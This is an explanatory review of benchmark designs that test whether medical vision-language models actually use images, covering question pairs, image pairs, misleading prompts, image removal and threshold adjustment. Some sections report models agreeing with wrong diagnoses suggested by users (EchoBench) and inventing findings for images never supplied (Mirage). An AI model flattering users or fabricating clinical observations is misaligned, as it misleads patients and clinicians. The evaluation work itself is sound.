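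Both tests are still in use. *Beyond Logits* (2026) uses them to evaluate ways of reducing false descriptions. *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts* (2026) uses POPE and adds a new set of questions about one present object and three absent ones per image. A program that always answers "no" would score 75% on that set.

### MediConfusion: one question, two images

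In *MediConfusion*, a test from the University of Southern California (USC), Sepehri, Fabian and colleagues (2025) applied the VQA v2 idea to radiology, but looked for images that models were likely to confuse. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored below the coin-flip rate on this test.

Sepehri and colleagues compared random pairs of images from ROCO, a collection of about 80,000 radiology images with captions, using two image encoders. BiomedCLIP learned from medical images and their captions, while DINOv2 learned from images alone and preserves more visual detail. They kept a pair if its images had a similarity of at least 0.9 when encoded by BiomedCLIP but no more than 0.75 when encoded by DINOv2. The images in such a pair look clearly different, but BiomedCLIP represents them as nearly the same.

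GPT-4 then used both captions to write one question with two possible answers, one correct for each image. A radiologist rated every question from 1 to 10 for correctness, relevance and language, and revised the wording where necessary. A pair stayed in the benchmark only if the question scored at least 5 for both images. The final set has 352 questions in 176 pairs and covers nine areas, such as the brain, the spine and the heart.

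The model sees one image at a time and passes a pair only if it answers correctly for both. As with single ProbMed pairs, random guessing passes 25% of pairs. The paper also reports a "confusion score", the share of pairs in which the model chose the same answer for both images.

The table shows seven of the 13 models. The last three columns are calculated from the two published accuracies. Sepehri and colleagues tried four methods with LLaVA-Med, and its row uses one of the two that scored best.

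| Model | Paired accuracy (%) | Averaged accuracy (%) | Pairs with both right | Pairs with one right | Pairs with neither right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 29.55 | 61.93 | 52 | 114 | 10 |
| o1 (OpenAI) | 21.59 | 57.95 | 38 | 128 | 10 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 19.89 | 51.14 | 35 | 110 | 31 |
| GPT-4o | 18.75 | 56.25 | 33 | 132 | 11 |
| InstructBLIP | 12.50 | 51.99 | 22 | 139 | 15 |
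| Claude 3 Opus | 8.52 | 50.85 | 15 | 149 | 12 |
| LLaVA-Med | 1.14 | 49.72 | 2 | 171 | 3 |
| Random guessing | 25.00 | 50.00 | 44 | 88 | 44 |

The abstract says that all the models scored below random guessing, but Gemini 2.0 Flash scored above it. Its margin is small, since random guessing would pass 52 or more pairs about one time in ten.

The counts show that some models got information from the images, even though their paired scores were worse than guessing. GPT-4o answered correctly for both images in 33 pairs and incorrectly for both in 11. A guesser would be equally likely to do either, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance less than once in 500 times. GPT-4o still scored below the 25% expected from guessing because it gave the same answer for both images in 75% of pairs, while a coin flip would do so in only 50%.

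Gemini 1.5 Pro passed two more pairs than GPT-4o but got both answers wrong in 31 pairs, although some of those may be replies the grading program could not interpret. Its answers differed between the two images more often than GPT-4o's, but when they differed, they were barely more likely to be right than wrong. It ranks above GPT-4o on paired accuracy but below it on averaged accuracy.

The three medical models did especially badly. LLaVA-Med chose the same answer in 97% of pairs. Its image encoder is BiomedCLIP, so Sepehri and colleagues had in effect selected images that would be hard for LLaVA-Med to tell apart. That selection can't explain the whole result, because another medical model, RadFM, uses a different kind of encoder and passed at most 5.68% of pairs. All three medical models had also been trained on the images and captions.

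The pairs were designed to be hard, so these scores don't show how often a model would confuse two ordinary scans. The scores are also old, since all the models in the table date from 2025 or earlier.

### What an image pair controls for

A model can't pass an image pair on the wording alone, because the question is the same for both images but the correct answers differ. In ProbMed, a program might pass by answering "yes" to common disease names and "no" to unusual ones. On an image pair, that program would give the same answer twice and fail.

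Conversely, a question pair, which keeps the image the same, can catch failures that an image pair misses. Suppose one chest X-ray shows a pleural effusion but no pneumothorax, another is normal, and a program answers "yes" to any question about disease if the X-ray looks unhealthy. If a tester asked about an effusion, the program would say "yes" for the first X-ray and "no" for the second, and so pass the image pair. But if the tester also asked whether the first X-ray showed a pneumothorax, the program would say "yes" again and fail the question pair, because it can tell a sick patient from a healthy one but can't tell which disease the patient has.

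The two images in a pair also differ in ways unrelated to the question. This is a particular concern in MediConfusion, which selects pairs of images that look very different. Some images contain arrows pointing to the abnormality, and one has the correct answer printed on it. Gurram and colleagues made image pairs by erasing lesions. These pairs have fewer irrelevant differences because most of the picture stays the same, but the editing can leave traces.

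ProbMed and MediConfusion also have different label problems. ProbMed usually labels a finding absent because the caption doesn't mention it. In MediConfusion, each image's correct answer comes from its own caption, and the radiologist checked that the question could be answered from the image. If a caption left something out, the other option could also be true of the image, but a radiologist looking at the image might notice.

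MediConfusion is less useful for identifying which answer a model tends to favor. Its two options can be any two phrases, so giving the same answer for both images shows that the model did not distinguish them, but not that it tends to say "yes".

### Med-R²: helpful and misleading questions

*Med-R²* (Ma, Niu et al., 2026) tested 14 models on questions about CT and MRI scans. Most tasks have a "positive" version meant to help the model, a "neutral" version that gives no direction, and a "negative" version meant to mislead it.

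One task shows a scan with the organs in different colors, including the duodenum (the first part of the small intestine) in green. The helpful version asks whether the duodenum is the green organ, the neutral version asks which of four colors it is, and the misleading version asks whether it is the blue organ.

The next table shows the results for lesion recognition. Hulu-Med is a family of medical models, Qwen models come from Alibaba, and GPT-5.2-thinking is an OpenAI model that newer models have replaced.

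| Accuracy on lesion recognition (%) | Helpful | Neutral | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hulu-Med-14B | 87.8 | 60.2 | 27.9 |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 82.7 | 59.2 | 33.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 90.8 | 44.1 | 27.2 |
| GPT-4o | 62.9 | 54.8 | 44.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 71.4 | 67.4 | 71.4 |

Most models did best on the helpful version and worst on the misleading one. Qwen2.5-VL-7B was an exception on this task. But on another task, which asks whether a marked area contains a lesion, its accuracy fell from 80.7% on the helpful version to 16.4% on the misleading one.

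Ma and colleagues conclude that the models follow cues in the question instead of checking the image. That may be right, but a habit of answering "yes" could produce the same pattern. In the duodenum example, a program that always says "yes" would score 100% on the helpful version and 0% on the misleading version while ignoring the hints. The misleading question is the same kind of adversarial question that ProbMed uses, but with a false color instead of a false finding.

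The neutral scores are hard to compare with the others because guessing has a 25% chance of picking the right color out of four, but a 50% chance of being right on the yes/no versions. Some of the fall from helpful to neutral could reflect the larger number of options.

Suggestibility means changing an answer because someone has suggested a different one. A model can be suggestible without favoring "yes". It might correctly answer that there is no lesion when asked a plain question, then report one after the prompt says that a lesion seems to be present. Testing for this requires asking the same question with and without the suggestion.

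One Med-R² task comes close to doing so. It shows several colored boxes and asks which contains a particular lesion. In the published example, the supposedly helpful version is a plain question with no hint. The misleading version adds "It seems to be blue?" when the correct box is yellow. Because the answer options are colors, a habit of saying "yes" can't explain a change in the score.

Hulu-Med-14B's accuracy on this task fell from 68.9% to 48.9% with the hint, which is good evidence that it was suggestible. GPT-5.2-thinking's accuracy fell only from 34.1% to 30.2%, but random guessing among the three boxes would score 33%. The model showed no ability to find the right box without the hint, so its small drop is not evidence of resistance.

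Med-R² reports separate averages for the helpful and misleading versions but no paired score. If each misleading lesion question had a helpful partner about the same image, the averages would be consistent with Hulu-Med-14B getting both right in anywhere from 15.7% to 27.9% of cases. The averages also can't show whether the model changed its answer on a given image.

Ma and colleagues also trained a Hulu-Med model further on their data. Its accuracy on lesion recognition rose from 86.4% to 88.4% for helpful questions, from 54.9% to 87.0% for neutral ones and from 20.7% to 51.9% for misleading ones. The paper labels it the 7B model, but its scores before training match those of the 4B model in the main results, so one of the labels is probably wrong.

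The training clearly helped on questions of this type, though a gap of 36.5 points remained between the helpful and misleading versions. It did not help on the misleading version of the organ-location task, where accuracy was 63.4% before training and 63.3% after. The training and test questions share templates and image sources, so some of the improvement may come from learning how Med-R² questions are written. Testing the trained model on a different benchmark would show how much of the improvement carries over.

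### False suggestions across five types of image

The benchmark by Cao and Peng, on which models resisted false clinical claims only 15.8% of the time, does not use pairs either. Its 250 ordinary questions were the starting point for three kinds of trick question. The first kind comes with the wrong type of image, the second assumes something false without stating it outright, and the third makes an explicit false claim. The images are CT and MRI scans, chest X-rays, ECGs (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) and pathology images.

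The ordinary and trick questions can't all be paired one-to-one within each type of image. For ECGs, 67 questions are ordinary but only 31 contain a false claim. Cao and Peng report accuracy by type of question and type of image, but not separately for yes/no questions, so their scores can't show whether a model favors "yes" or "no".

Other paired and adversarial tests show that a model's accuracy on ordinary questions is a poor guide to how it handles false assumptions. Google's MedGemma 4B and 27B both scored 51.2% on ordinary questions, but on questions with a hidden false assumption, the 4B model scored 2.4% and the 27B model scored 70.0%. Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-4B and Qwen3-VL-8B also had similar scores on ordinary questions, at 64.8% and 62.8%, but scored 19.6% and 38.0% when the question made an explicit false claim.

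The hidden assumptions, like the explicit claims, have no true counterparts for comparison, so MedGemma-27B may simply object to assumptions more readily.

### Medical-Checklist: one image, two captions

*Medical-Checklist* (Limanond, Suganuma and Okatani, 2026) uses a forced choice, which removes the effect of favoring "yes". Each item has one image and two captions, the original and a copy with one medical term changed. For example, the original might describe a plain chest X-ray showing fluid around both lungs, while the altered caption calls it an arteriogram, an image of the arteries. The model must choose the correct caption, and random guessing scores 50%.

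The benchmark has 65,464 items based on 53,556 images from ROCO and from MedICaT, which also supplied most ProbMed images. A program replaced each term with a random one from the same category, such as body parts, diseases or medical devices. It used a standard medical vocabulary to avoid replacing a term with a synonym, a safeguard that Yan and colleagues do not describe for ProbMed. Limanond and colleagues checked the terms and categories in 100 items and found no errors, but that check did not establish that every altered caption was false for its image.

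They tested four medical models from 2022 and 2023:

| Model | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| M3AE | 61.76 |
| LLaVA-Med | 54.25 |
| MedCLIP | 50.12 |
| PMC-CLIP | 49.72 |

Only LLaVA-Med answers in words. MedCLIP and PMC-CLIP calculate how well each caption matches the image, and the caption with the higher score counts as the model's choice. M3AE works similarly. LLaVA-Med had to reply "Caption A" or "Caption B" and failed to do so on 51.6% of the items. Its score of 54.25% covers only the remaining items. If the unusable replies counted as wrong, it would score about 26%.

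M3AE scored 76.2% when the altered term was a diagnostic procedure, such as the type of scan, but only 53.7% when it was a spatial term such as "left" or "right". The models that Yan and colleagues tested on ProbMed were also much better at identifying scan types than positions.

Further training on one category of items taught LLaVA-Med to answer in the required format. It then scored 65.07% on the other 14 categories, and 69.72% when its training also included questions about pathology images. The task format therefore caused some of its original difficulty, though even the best version chose the wrong caption about 30% of the time. The size of the improvement is unclear because the paper gives the original accuracy as 54.25% in one place and 59.52% in another.

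A random substitution often produces nonsense, so a model might recognize the false caption without the image. Limanond and colleagues reject this objection because three of the models process each caption separately and can't compare them directly, and because LLaVA-Med would have scored almost 100% if the text alone were enough.

Neither reason is conclusive. A model that scores captions separately could still give a nonsensical caption a lower score. LLaVA-Med's low score shows that it did not make good use of any clues in the text, but a better language model might, and its high scores would then be poor evidence that it had understood the images. Limanond and colleagues could have measured the problem by giving a strong language model the captions alone, but they report no such test.

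### What each design can detect

The next table compares how four imaginary programs would do on each type of test. The first always gives the same answer. The second judges what is plausible from the question's words alone. The third says that any disease it is asked about is present if the image looks unhealthy. The last reads images perfectly but accepts any suggestion in the question.

| Program | Two questions, one image (ProbMed) | One question, two images (MediConfusion) | Helpful and misleading yes/no questions (Med-R²) | Two captions, one image (Medical-Checklist) |
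|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant answer | Fails | Fails | Falls from 100% to 0% if the answer is "yes" | Scores about 50% |
| Plausibility from words | Can pass | Fails | Can do well on both | Can pass |
| "Yes" if the image looks unhealthy | Fails | Passes if only one patient is ill | Large drop | Scores about 50% on disease terms |
| Accepts suggestions | Passes | Passes | Large drop | Passes |

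A large drop on Med-R² is the hardest result to interpret because three of the four programs would produce one. A good score on Medical-Checklist is also ambiguous, since a program could get one without seeing any images. Failing an image pair leaves less doubt about the role of wording, but it doesn't show why the model failed to distinguish the images.

Testers can combine question pairs with image pairs, as the general-purpose benchmark NaturalBench does. For example, they could ask whether each of two X-rays shows an effusion and whether it shows a pneumothorax, when one shows only an effusion and the other only a pneumothorax. A program that relied only on the words would fail because it would give the same two answers for both X-rays. One that said "yes" whenever a patient looked ill would also fail, because it would answer "yes" to all four questions. Random guessing would get all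 four right 6.25% of the time. A program that accepts suggestions would still pass, so testers would need to repeat the questions with a misleading hint to detect it.

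## Does failing a pair show that the model is not reading the image?

A failed pair shows only that at least one of the two answers did not match the key, not that the model ignored the image. A model that ignored the image can fail this way, but so can one that used the image and overlooked a faint finding, misread a negated question or was graded against a wrong label. To tell these cases apart, a tester has to change one thing at a time and ask again.

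Suppose a model fails a pair of questions about an X-ray that shows a lung nodule (a small round spot) but no pneumothorax. The table lists seven possible explanations and an observation that would support each.

| Explanation | Observation that would support it |
|---|---|
| Answer habit | The model gives the same answer to nearly every question and with any image, but shows no such lean when it has to choose between two statements |
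| Language prior (relying on what is usually true) | Without the image, the model still says "yes" to common findings and "no" to rare ones |
| Weak perception | The model is right about large, obvious nodules and wrong about faint ones |
| Trouble with negation | The model fails on "Are the lungs free of nodules?" but passes when the same question has no negation |
| Agreement with the question | The answer changes when the tester adds, removes or reverses a suggestion |
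| Refusal | The reply gives neither answer |
| Wrong label | A radiologist who has not seen the key finds a pneumothorax |

These explanations can overlap. A model that can't make out a faint nodule still has to answer, and its answer may then depend on a habit or on how common nodules are. A tester can spot refusals by reading the replies, and a radiologist can check the label. Testing the other explanations requires experiments.

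### Removing the image

If a model answers correctly without the image, the answer must have come from something else. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested four commercial models on six benchmarks, leaving out the images or videos without mentioning that anything was missing. On average, the models kept 70–80% of the accuracy they had with the full input.

The models often described images that nobody had supplied, which Asadi and colleagues call the mirage effect. On a separate set of 200 questions without images, the models they tested did this without expressing doubt more than 60% of the time on average. When asked to interpret a missing chest X-ray, GPT-5 wrote a report in the standard radiology format stating that there was no acute abnormality.

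The 70–80% figure is not adjusted for guessing. For example, Asadi and colleagues used 430 yes/no questions from VQA-RAD, one of the six benchmarks. A model that scored 70% on these questions with images and guessed at random without them would keep 71% of its accuracy. Guessing inflates scores less on multiple-choice questions with more options. The next table covers two such benchmarks, MicroVQA (microscope images) and MedXpertQA (clinical cases). The scores without images come from the published counts of correct answers.

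| Accuracy (%) | MicroVQA, no images | MicroVQA, images | MedXpertQA, no images | MedXpertQA, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 43.8 | 61.5 | 43.9 | 65.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9 | 63.5 | 49.2 | 65.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 32.1 | 68.8 | 37.9 | 77.8 |

Random guessing among five options would score 20%, so all three models got a good deal from the text. But Asadi and colleagues write that, for every model and benchmark, accuracy without images exceeded the gain from adding them. By these counts, that is false for Gemini 3 Pro, which gained 36.7 and 39.9 points from the images. It scored highest of the three models with images and lowest without them.

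A model's score also depends on how the tester removes the image. GPT-5.1 scored lower on most question types when the prompt said the image was missing and asked for a guess. A tester who announces the removal may therefore underestimate how much a model can answer from the text alone.

Smaller models also lose accuracy without images. In *LiteMedCoT-VL* (2026), removing the images lowered the accuracy of two Qwen3-VL models by 15.8 and 17.4 points. Two other models both fell to 21.9%, below the 25% expected from guessing, which could mean that they always chose the same letter. However, one model in *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* scored higher without images than with them.

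### How much the image adds on Polish exams

Removing the image is most informative when someone has first judged whether the question needs it. For *Polish Medical Visual Question Answering*, Pokrywka, Grzybowski and colleagues (2026) collected 286 five-option questions with images from Poland's specialist exams for doctors and dentists. They judged that 140 depend mainly on the image and that, in the other 146, the text supplies some or all of the necessary information.

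| Accuracy (%) | Text matters, no image | Text matters, image | Image dominant, no image | Image dominant, image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6, with reasoning | 80.8 | 84.3 | 54.3 | 73.6 |
| GPT-5.6, without reasoning | 82.2 | 83.6 | 42.9 | 72.1 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 68.5 | 74.0 | 36.4 | 47.1 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 76.7 | 76.0 | 45.0 | 52.1 |
| LLaVA-Bielik-11B | 44.5 | 48.0 | 29.3 | 28.6 |

GPT-5.6 clearly used the images. On the image-dominant questions, having the image raised its score by 19 points with reasoning (working through the problem before answering) and by 29 points without it. LLaVA-Bielik, a model adapted to Polish, gained nothing from the images. Reasoning raised GPT-5.6's score by 11 points without the image but by only about one point with it, so reasoning mostly helped the model use the text.

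Pokrywka and colleagues also tried leaving out the question but keeping the image and the options. This generally lowered performance more than leaving out the image, and they conclude that the models rely more on text than on visual evidence. The comparison only weakly supports that conclusion, because without the question a doctor wouldn't know what to look for either and would probably do badly too. On the questions with images for which human results exist, the average candidate scored 70.1% and GPT-5.6 with reasoning scored 77.8%.

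### Replacing the image

Removing the image shows what a model can do with the text alone, but not whether it uses the image when it has one, because it may behave differently when the image is missing. Lotfinia and colleagues tested how models behave without the right image, using questions about whether a finding was present in a chest X-ray. With no image, Gemma-4-26B declined every question, while Qwen3-VL-32B answered and said "yes" 30.5% of the time. With a photograph of a cat instead, Qwen3-VL-32B never said "yes", and Gemma-4-26B usually objected that there was no chest. A model's answer habits with missing or irrelevant images may therefore not be the ones that affect its answers about real X-rays.

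Swapping in another patient's image avoids this problem but creates a different one. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), shuffling the images changed 39.8% of the answers from a model trained with images. The paper concludes that the other 60.2% "ignore image content entirely". That does not follow, because the right answer may be the same for both images. If half of the patients have a finding, a perfect reader would give the same answer after about half of the random swaps.

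Lotfinia and colleagues avoid this problem by controlling the label when they swap X-rays. Four of the systems they tested changed 48–60% of their correct answers when the new X-ray had the opposite label, compared with 18–26% when it had the same label. These systems used the images, but they kept about half of their correct answers when the new X-ray made those answers wrong.

One of the four systems has no language model, so language priors cannot explain its unchanged answers. It consists of simple classifiers, one for each finding, that use only image features. It changed more answers than the other three, but still left about 40% of its originally correct answers unchanged after an opposite-label swap. Weak perception, perhaps combined with a learned estimate of how common each finding is, can therefore leave answers unchanged without any influence from the wording.

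Editing one image is a more precise test than swapping two. In the erasure experiment by Gurram and colleagues, nine commercial models reported a finding on about 40–60% of the images from which a lesion had been erased, but on only 9.0% to 30.9% of images that never had one. A fixed tendency to answer "yes" would give similar rates on both sets. The difference suggests that the models responded to traces of the lesion or to its surroundings. The comparison isn't exact, though, because some of the lesion-free images show different parts of the body.

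### Information that does not reach the answer

A model may also pick up information from the image and still give the wrong answer. The classifiers that Nourbakhsh and colleagues trained on models' internal states can test for this if the researchers account for clues in the text. For Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, such a classifier answered 76.0% of the VQA-RAD questions correctly with the real images and 68.4% after retraining with black ones. On SLAKE, another set of medical image questions, it got 82.4% and 67.2%. The real images therefore added about 8 points on VQA-RAD and about 15 on SLAKE.

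Gemma-4B gained 20 points on VQA-RAD with a classifier, reaching 72%. The high scores with black images make it unclear how much of that gain came from reading the images. If the classifier could also reach about 68% without images, most of the gain came from the text.

Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, searched the internal activity of two open models for signs that an answer didn't depend on the image. They counted an answer as mirage-like if the model gave the same answer in similar words with and without the image. They paired each mirage-like answer with the model's answer to a reworded version of the same question about the same image. When given the reworded question without the image, the model had asked for the image. On VQA-RAD, a simple classifier used the models' internal activity to tell the two kinds of answer apart 72–75% of the time, compared with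 50% for guessing.

They suggest that a model gives mirage-like answers either because it relies on patterns in the text or because it forms something like a false image. This is a hypothesis, and their labels are uncertain. A model that guessed correctly without the image and then checked the guess against the real image could give the same answer in similar words.

### General knowledge or the words of the prompt

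Text can mislead a model that relies on what is usually true or accepts something false in the prompt. In *VTK-Bench*, Lu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these two errors using 300 sets of everyday images and questions. For example, the prompt might state that a drone has six propellers when the photograph shows eight and general knowledge suggests four. The model chooses among the three numbers, and its choice is supposed to show whether it followed the image, the prompt or general knowledge.

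Before the main test, each model had to answer correctly about an ordinary image, and then give the usual answer with no image. The 11 open models passed both checks on 94–98% of the sets. The table shows six of these models.

| Answers that followed (%) | Image | General knowledge | Prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 79.7 | 18.2 | 2.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 63.9 | 29.6 | 6.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 55.7 | 33.8 | 10.5 |
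| Qwen3-VL-4B | 37.6 | 47.7 | 14.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 34.2 | 52.1 | 13.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 17.9 | 42.5 | 39.6 |

Lu and colleagues conclude that language priors are the more common problem. However, the answer based on general knowledge was always option A, while the other two answers switched between B and C. Option A was also the right answer in both preliminary checks. A program that always chose A would pass the checks and appear to rely entirely on general knowledge, so the middle column could partly reflect a tendency to choose the first option. Rotating all three answers among the options would show whether it does.

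The checks don't rule out weak perception either. In the ordinary photograph, the image, the prompt and general knowledge all give the same answer, so a model could pass without being able to count propellers. A medical version would first need to check that the model can recognize the unusual feature when nothing in the prompt contradicts it.

### Agreement with a wrong suggestion

*EchoBench* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested agreement directly. The researchers took 2,122 multiple-choice questions about diagnoses from medical images and added a wrong suggestion from a supposed patient, medical student or doctor. The patient might mention something read online, and the doctor might cite years of experience. The "sycophancy rate" is the share of questions on which the model chose the suggested answer. A habit of saying "yes" can't explain the choice, because the options are diagnoses.

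The average rate was 98.75% for LLaVA-Med-v1.5, 59.15% for GPT-4.1 and 45.98% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, all older models. These rates include mistakes the models might have made anyway. Without a suggestion, GPT-4.1 was wrong on 33.69% of the questions. Even if it chose the suggested answer on all of those questions, the suggestion must have turned a right answer into a wrong one on at least 25% of all questions. The same calculation gives at least 31.5% for LLaVA-Med-v1.5, nearly all of the 32.75% it got right without a suggestion. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it gives only about 3%, so its rate is much weaker evidence of agreement.

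Yuan and colleagues also kept only prompts that had misled models in preliminary trials, so ordinary remarks from users would probably have less effect than the rates suggest.

ProbMed's questions make no such suggestions, but some contain an assumption. "Is an expansive lesion present in the right thalamus?" may bias a model toward answering as if there is a lesion somewhere. A tester could check whether that matters by asking where the lesion is, if there is one, and seeing whether the model's answer is still the thalamus.

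### Trouble with "no" in the wording

Negation could explain some failures on the hand-made VQA-RAD pairs, but it does not explain failures on ProbMed well, because those questions are worded positively.

*CXR-ContraBench* (Fang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) showed models a chest X-ray and asked which finding was present. The options included the right finding, the same finding with "no" in front of it, and another finding. On 235 such questions, Google's MedGemma-4B chose the negated option 153 times and the right one 74 times. For an X-ray showing consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material), the negated option was "No consolidation", even though the question asked which finding was present.

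To find out how much of this came from negation, Fang and colleagues repeated 210 of the questions with two absent findings as the wrong options and no negated option.

| Accuracy (%) | With a negated option | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B | 30.00 | 56.67 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 30.00 | 46.19 |
| MedGemma-27B | 50.95 | 60.95 |
| GPT-4o | 62.38 | 45.71 |

The first three models improved, so the negated option had caused many of their mistakes. But they were still wrong 39–54% of the time, which suggests they also had trouble recognizing the findings. GPT-4o got worse, apparently because it had trouble telling findings apart and the negated option had been easy to reject.

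Other researchers kept the meaning fixed and changed only the wording. Abbasi, Taghipour and Beheshti (2026), in *NAST*, wrote matched multiple-choice questions for 6,965 chest X-ray studies. One version might say "no pneumonia" and the other "aerated lungs". All seven medical models did worse on the negated version. On the general test in *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (2025), most models scored at or just above the 25% expected from guessing. The models in both studies score how well a caption matches an image rather than write answers, so these results may not apply to chatbots.

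### When the habit is to say "no"

Some language models lean toward "no" even when no image is involved. *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models* (Song, Yu and Yoon, 2025) tested four models on the same factual questions in two formats. One format required a "yes" or "no", and the other offered a choice between two statements with the same meanings. The models leaned further toward the negative answer in the yes/no format, and the effect was largest when they lacked the relevant knowledge.

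If the same happens with images, a model could answer "no" because it can't make out a finding, and the tester might mistake this for a correct denial. Asking the question in both formats would help reveal this error. Further training can also reverse a model's preference for one answer. In *VaPR* (2025), models that had favored "yes" on paired questions about everyday images came to favor "no".

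*Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) also reports a bias toward "no", but its data don't support that description well. Braun asked five models questions about legal texts, first as a neutral choice between options A and B, then as a yes/no question about option A. On the English questions, GPT-4o chose B 1,265 times in the neutral format and said "no", which means the same as B, 2,145 times in the yes/no format.

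A further version asked whether the model disagreed with option A, so "no" now meant A. GPT-4o said "no" 1,476 times, which is less often than it had chosen A in the neutral version (2,129 times). Braun counts this as an increase by comparing it with the 1,265 choices of B, but B now corresponds to "yes". In English, all five models moved away from option A, whether avoiding it required a "no" or a "yes". This may be because the neutral version always listed A first, and a preference for the first option would no longer have any effect in the other versions.

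### Passing a pair without reading the image

Passing a pair doesn't prove that a model used the image, because a model can reject an implausible adversarial question from its wording alone. Gurram and colleagues point out that if a test keeps the image fixed, it can't show that a correct "no" came from the image.

Published questions can easily contain text clues to the answer. Pokrywka and colleagues illustrate their benchmark with a question that shows a head CT scan and asks which of five statements about the injury is false. Four describe bleeding between the skull and the brain's outer membrane, and the fifth describes bleeding beneath that membrane. A reader who knows the subject can pick the odd one out without looking at the scan.

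CXR-ContraBench has a simpler clue. When the question asks which finding is present, the right answer is always the one that also appears with "no" in front of it. A program that looked for this pattern would score 100% on the 235 questions without receiving an X-ray.

A model can learn such patterns from examples. Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark. On test questions it had not seen, the model beat the commercial models and scored more than 10% higher than radiologists on average. The text of ReXVQA therefore contains strong clues to the answers, but this result doesn't show that the commercial models used them, since they had not gone through this training.

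Asadi and colleagues propose removing every question that any of the models under comparison can answer without its image. On three benchmarks, this left only 23–26% of the questions. The method also removes questions that a model guessed correctly by luck. Three models guessing independently would eliminate 49% of five-option questions and 87.5% of yes/no questions. Every model answered the remaining questions wrong without the image, so a model that still relies on the text can score below chance. GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on the remaining MicroVQA questions.

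For yes/no pairs, it would be better to keep all the questions and compare the share of pairs a model passes with and without images. If it passed 40% of pairs with images and 35% without, the images would have added little, regardless of the pass rate expected from guessing.

### Tests that would settle a case

A tester could ask both questions about the X-ray with a nodule and three other images, then ask them again with no image. One of the three is a copy with the nodule erased, and another is a control copy with a patch of the same shape erased elsewhere, as in the experiment by Gurram and colleagues. The third is a different X-ray that shows a pneumothorax and no nodule.

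| Image | Is there a nodule? | Is there a pneumothorax? |
|---|---|---|
| Original X-ray | Yes | No |
| Nodule erased | No | No |
| Same-shaped patch erased elsewhere | Yes | No |
| Different X-ray with a pneumothorax only | No | Yes |
| No image, with no mention of its absence | Should ask for the image | Should ask for the image |

A model that answered all eight yes/no questions correctly would almost certainly be using the images, since random guessing would get all eight right only once in 256 attempts on average. Erasing the nodule tests whether the first "yes" depended on it, and the control edit tests whether the model was merely reacting to signs of editing. The X-ray with a pneumothorax is necessary because without it the correct answer to the second question would always be "no".

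The pattern of mistakes would narrow down the cause of a failed pair. If the model answered "yes" to every question, including those asked without an image, that would suggest a habit of saying "yes". A model that always said "yes" to nodules and "no" to pneumothoraces would pass the original pair, but its mistakes on the other images would show that it was relying on the names of the findings. If the nodule answers were all correct and the pneumothorax answers were all "yes", the model would be using the image for one finding and not the other. The tester could then try a larger, more obvious pneumothorax and a neutral choice between two statements, to check whether the model has trouble seeing that finding or tends to say "yes" when asked about it.

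Specialists would have to confirm that the nodule was gone and that the other labels were right. The tester would also have to include many patients, because one set of answers can't show how often the model makes the same mistake. Where possible, the test should include unedited images of the same patient with and without the finding, since doctors don't work with images edited to remove a lesion.

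## Can training, prompting or a changed threshold remove the habit?

A tester can cancel a model's constant lean toward "yes" or "no" without changing the model, by adjusting the probability of "yes" above which an answer counts as "yes". This adds no information from the image but can raise paired accuracy a great deal, so it is the baseline that other remedies should beat. Better prompts and further training have also raised scores, but experiments so far have not made clear how much of the gain came from better use of the image.

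### Moving the cut-off

To choose its first word, a model gives every possible word a score. If *y* and *n* are the scores of "yes" and "no", the tester can calculate

probability of "yes" = exp(*y*) ÷ (exp(*y*) + exp(*n*))

and count the answer as "yes" if the result is above a cut-off, normally 0.5.

Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 for an X-ray that shows a pleural effusion and 0.7 for one that doesn't. With a cut-off of 0.5, it reports an effusion both times. Raising the cut-off to 0.8 makes both answers right, but the model is no better at detecting effusions. It had already given the X-ray with the effusion the higher probability. If it had given both X-rays 0.9, no cut-off would have made both answers right.

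In signal detection theory, this changes the criterion and leaves *d*′ alone.

A single cut-off works only if the model's bias toward "yes" or "no" is similar for every question. Suppose the same model gives "yes" a probability of 0.4 when an X-ray shows a nodule and 0.2 when it doesn't. Nodules then need a cut-off between 0.2 and 0.4, and effusions need one between 0.7 and 0.9. This problem probably arises on ProbMed too. On brain CT scans, MiniGPT-v2 accepted almost any type of scan but rejected nearly every wrong organ, so a cut-off that fixed its answers about scan type could make its answers about organs worse.

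### One cut-off or many

*NaturalBench* (2024) tested both approaches on everyday photographs. Each item has two similar photographs and two questions, and the right answer to each question differs between the photographs. The researchers chose pairs of photographs whose captions an image-matching model mixed up. ChatGPT wrote questions from the captions, and the researchers kept a question only if two people agreed on its answers. A model earns a point if it answers both questions correctly for both photographs. People did so 92.1% of the time, OpenAI's o3 55.1% and GPT-4o 39.6%.

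The researchers then tried two ways of moving the cut-off. One used the single cut-off that gave the best score on the whole benchmark. The other set a separate cut-off for each item, so that the model answered two of the four combinations one way and two the other.

| All four answers right (%) | Ordinary cut-off | One cut-off for the benchmark | New cut-off for each item |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 (13B) | 14.4 | 16.5 | 49.7 |
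| LLaVA-OneVision (7B) | 28.6 | 28.7 | 67.8 |
| GPT-4o | 40.5 | 40.7 | 75.6 |
| Random guessing | 6.25 | 6.25 | 16.7 |

The last column shows that the models often ranked the combinations correctly even when their answers were wrong. But nobody could use this method in practice, because it relies on knowing that the answers are split two and two. That knowledge also makes guessing easier, since there are only six ways to choose two combinations out of four.

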